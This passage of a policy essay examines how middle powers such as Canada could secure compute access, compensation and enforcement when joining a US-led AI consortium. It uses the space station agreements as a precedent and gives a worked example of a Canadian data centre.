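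| Middle-power project | Appointed managers under the members' oversight | For the founders to decide, probably under licence | Guaranteed access, perhaps in proportion to its contribution |

### Turning the station's rules into AI terms

The easiest station rule to copy is a fixed share, such as 2% of the consortium's computing power. But the American cuts of 2001 showed that a percentage does not protect a partner if the leader shrinks the total, so the partner should also ask for a minimum amount.

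The hard part of guaranteeing a partner's access is choosing what to measure. A minimum number of today's chips would lose value as better chips arrived, and unlimited use of today's model would be worth little once everyone else had a better one. A partner would do better to ask for computing power on whatever chips the leader is using at the time, and for access to each new model within, say, 30 days of the leader first using it. The United States might agree to that for models it sells commercially, but it would be much less willing for a model it wanted to keep secret for military or intelligence work.

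Canada could also save up its crew places on the station for years. Computing time is harder to save, because an hour when a chip sits idle can't be used later. A partner could take extra hours later instead, but those hours would be on newer chips and worth more, so the agreement would have to set how many old hours equal one new hour.

The right to operate its own part of the project would let a partner staff its own data centre and keep it running as before during a dispute. This gives the partner some control over that site, but little over the project if the leader has another copy of the model and enough chips elsewhere.

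Forethought's shutdown switches and divided weights are meant to solve that problem. Dividing the weights works best for a stored copy, because a data centre has to use the weights to run the model. Special hardware might keep them hidden while the model runs, but whoever controls the building would have the time and physical access to defeat it. Similarly, a shutdown switch in Texas would give Canada little assurance if American staff could disconnect it.

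The leader should owe a partner notice and compensation whenever it cancels, pauses or redesigns the project in a way that makes the partner's contribution useless. The terms for Gateway promised only "appropriate recognition", but an AI agreement could state a formula, such as the partner's spending minus an allowance for the years of use the partner has already had. A year's notice is a long time in AI, so the leader might prefer to pay more and leave sooner.

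Early benefits are probably the easiest protection for the leader to give. Just as Canada received its Artemis II flight before delivering its arm, an AI partner could receive access to existing models when it signs, years before its own data centre opens. To protect the leader in case the partner never finishes the data centre, the two sides could increase access as construction reaches agreed stages.

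The leader will also want a guarantee that a foreign parliament cannot turn off the power during a training run. Canada gave a very broad guarantee of this kind for its robotic arm. A narrower one would let the United States run an AI site only if the partner actually failed to supply it, only for a fixed period, and only while paying rent. To keep the site permanently, the United States would have to pay an agreed price before taking ownership.

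### An example with a Canadian data centre

Suppose Canada joins an American-led consortium in 2027 and promises to supply a 500-megawatt data centre, with electricity, for ten years. The figures here are invented. Canada spends US$5 billion on the building and grid connection, and an American company owns the chips inside. The site opens at the start of 2029.

In return, Canada gets 1% of the consortium's computing power. The partners plan to build 10,000 megawatts, so Canada expects to get 100.

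In January 2030 the United States decides to concentrate on larger sites in Texas. It cuts the total to 6,000 megawatts and stops using the Canadian site. Canada can find another use for the empty building, but recovers only US$2 billion.

Without special protection, Canada gets one year of access, loses US$3 billion and has to find another buyer for the electricity. At full load the 500-megawatt site would use 4.38 million megawatt-hours a year (500 megawatts × 8,760 hours), worth about US$220 million at US$50 per megawatt-hour.

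Now suppose Canada had negotiated better terms. It receives access to American models from 2027. Its computing share cannot fall below 80 megawatts, even if 1% of the total is only 60. The United States must give a year's notice and keep buying electricity during that year. It must also compensate Canada for the unused part of the US$5 billion, spread evenly over ten years, minus whatever Canada recovers from the building.

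The site would then close at the end of 2030, after two years of use, with 80% of its cost, or US$4 billion, remaining. Canada would recover US$2 billion of that, and the United States would owe the other US$2 billion.

| Result for Canada | Without these terms | With these terms |
|---|---|---|
| Access to models | 2029 | 2027 to 2030 |
| Computing power in 2030 | None | 80 megawatts |
| Electricity sales to the consortium in 2030 | None | About US$220 million |
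| Compensation | None guaranteed | US$2 billion |
| Building costs not recovered | US$3 billion | US$1 billion |

The remaining US$1 billion is what Canada would have spent on two years of use anyway, so it has lost very little on the building. It still has to find another way to get advanced AI after 2030. The agreement could let Canada buy the chips in its data centre, but it would also have to include American permission to keep them there, or the United States could block the sale.

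These terms would also cost the United States something. If its negotiators thought there was a one-in-five chance that it would leave early, the promise of compensation would have an expected cost of about US$400 million. They might offer Canada a smaller share of the computing power in return. Canada could still benefit from that exchange, because it would find a US$3 billion loss much harder to absorb than the United States would.

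Forethought's voting rules would not have saved the Canadian site. Closing one data centre is not on the list of major decisions, so the United States could do it with its own 52% of the vote. Half the computing power would have to stay outside the United States, but the project could still meet that requirement by moving Canada's portion to Australia.

### What could enforce the terms

No court could make the United States keep using a data centre in Canada. Governments could agree in advance to binding arbitration, which the station treaty lacks, but arbitrators could realistically award only money, and the United States might refuse to pay it.

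Canada would be safer if the United States deposited the money in advance with a bank in another country. A deposit of US$4.5 billion would be enough to cover the building after its first year, and the United States could get some of it back each year as the building aged. The bank would pay Canada if the site closed early. Congress would probably dislike leaving so much money idle, so a smaller deposit that covered part of the loss is more likely.

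Canada could also require the American company to sign the agreement, and sue it for breaking it. But the company would almost certainly ask for an exception for government orders. Anthropic's suspension of two models after the American directive of June 2026 shows why that exception matters. Canada could ask the company to pay compensation even for a cut-off ordered by the American government, but the company would charge more for taking that risk.

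Threatening to cut off electricity would work against only some breaches. If the United States reduced Canada's access to models while still using the Canadian site, Canada could credibly threaten to cut off the site's power, at least where the agreement allowed this. The threat would be useless if the United States wanted to leave. Canada, Europe and Japan had the same difficulty with Gateway.

Forethought suggests that a small group of democracies form a coalition before negotiating with Washington. This is sensible, since the station partners mostly bargained with NASA separately. Coalition members could strengthen one another by agreeing that a breach against one would let all of them reduce their contributions. But it is hard to imagine the Netherlands giving up sales of ASML's machines because the United States had closed a data centre in Canada. A promise to stop expanding joint projects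 until the dispute was over would be easier to believe, because the Dutch would lose less by keeping it.

The United States could also give a trusted third party the weights of an older model, to be released to partners if it cut off their access without good reason. The United States would worry about theft and misuse, but the danger would be smaller once anyone could download an equally capable model. The copy would also be worth less to a partner by then, though it could still be useful if the partner had built public services around that particular model and needed time to replace it.

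### The American case against sharing control

The United States has good reasons to refuse many of these terms. It controls about three-quarters of the world's AI computing power, according to Abecassis and colleagues, and its companies build most of the leading models. A partner that supplies 1% of a project's resources is asking for a lot if it wants a say in when the United States can use the result.

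Security is a stronger objection, since sharing the weights makes them easier to steal. Forethought accepts that an international project could be harder to secure than a purely American one. It also warns that, with more bureaucracy, the project could fall behind its competitors or make bad decisions about dangerous systems.

American officials would also remember how much the United States paid Russia for crew flights. A partner with the power to stop a training run could ask for more money at the worst moment. If nine governments each had a shutdown switch, a mistake, cyberattack or political crisis affecting any one of the switches could stop the system. The designers could require several governments to act together, but then Canada could not protect itself by acting alone.

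Forethought thinks the United States could still gain from sharing some control. Partners would pay part of the cost and could guarantee supplies of chips and chipmaking machines. Foreign researchers might be more willing to help if their countries had a say, and some of the best American researchers might refuse to work for a government project if the United States kept all the control. Forethought also hopes that an international project would make it harder for one country or leader to use AI to establish a dictatorship.

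Its list of possible threats against the United States is less convincing. It includes withholding chipmaking equipment, supplying China instead and even attacking data centres. Forethought admits that many of these are far outside what governments would do today, but expects that to change if governments believe AGI is close. Such threats could just as easily persuade Washington to keep its allies out.

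The United States would find it easier to accept limits on how it treats a partner's own property than a foreign veto over American models. Notice, compensation and early access cost money, and a negotiator can estimate how much. Some of these terms might save the United States money by making partners willing to build sites they would otherwise consider too risky.

### Joining, building separately or keeping both options

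A country that joins a consortium with the United States would probably get better AI sooner than it could build for itself. It could spend its money on electricity or testing and leave the expensive training to American companies. Forethought adds that staying out would leave other countries with less control over AGI without stopping the United States from building it.

Abecassis and colleagues think this dependence is too dangerous. The leader could withdraw access, copy sensitive data or charge more once a country relied on its models. Avoiding advanced AI would leave the country poorer and weaker, so they want middle powers to build a third option. According to the University of Oxford, co-author Ben Harack thinks middle powers working together could be "a strong third voice" between the United States and China.

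If the other G7 countries built a rival project together, they would start far behind the United States. In October 2025, they had computing power equal to about 79,000 Nvidia H100 chips, compared with 1,079,000 in the United States. Planned European sites would add several hundred thousand chips, but the partnership would still have to buy most of them from American companies, so the US government could slow the project by refusing export licences.

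The plan is more optimistic about talent. It finds that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China. Some of them left their home countries for American companies, and the partnership would have to persuade them to come back. It could offer interesting work and a more open project, but it would also need to pay well and provide enough chips.

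The cost may be lower than Abecassis and colleagues expected, at least for a single model. Figures Anthropic published in December 2026 suggest that outsiders had overestimated how much computing power its models took to train. A middle-power project could benefit from the lower cost, but the American companies would be improving their methods at the same time.

Governments can also download open-weight models. The best are now Chinese and some months behind the leading American systems. A country that runs one on its own chips can query it without anyone's permission and keep using it even if the developer stops publishing new versions.

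Abecassis and colleagues argue that this is not enough. Some licences forbid certain uses, and governments may block the release of more powerful models for security reasons. A Chinese model could also contain political bias or hidden weaknesses. A government might accept those risks for translating documents but not for running its power grid. American startups nevertheless use Chinese open models, so these models are good enough for a lot of ordinary work.

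An open model gives a smaller partner leverage in negotiations with the United States, because the partner can use it and accept the lower quality if American terms get too bad. That leverage shrinks if the quality gap grows, or if the United States makes giving up Chinese models a condition of joining.

Brookings argues for keeping both options and advises middle powers against seeking self-sufficiency or cutting themselves off from useful partnerships. Chatham House similarly finds that most countries cannot achieve complete technological independence but can have some control. The main drawback is cost, because a country that pays for both an American-led project and a separate one may do neither well.

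A cheaper way to keep both options would be to join the American project but run some AI at home. In the example, Canada could reserve 50 of its 500 megawatts for its own chips and use them to run open models. The chips would probably cost more than US$1 billion. Hospitals and government offices could then keep using AI if the United States cut off access, although Canada could not train a leading model with that capacity.

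Joining a consortium on protective terms seems a better choice for most middle powers than immediately trying to build a complete rival. A larger joint project becomes more attractive if several countries commit money for many years and can secure their chips, or if the United States refuses to offer any reliable access. Those countries would need to start before a crisis, because data centres take years to build and the United States could ban exports overnight.
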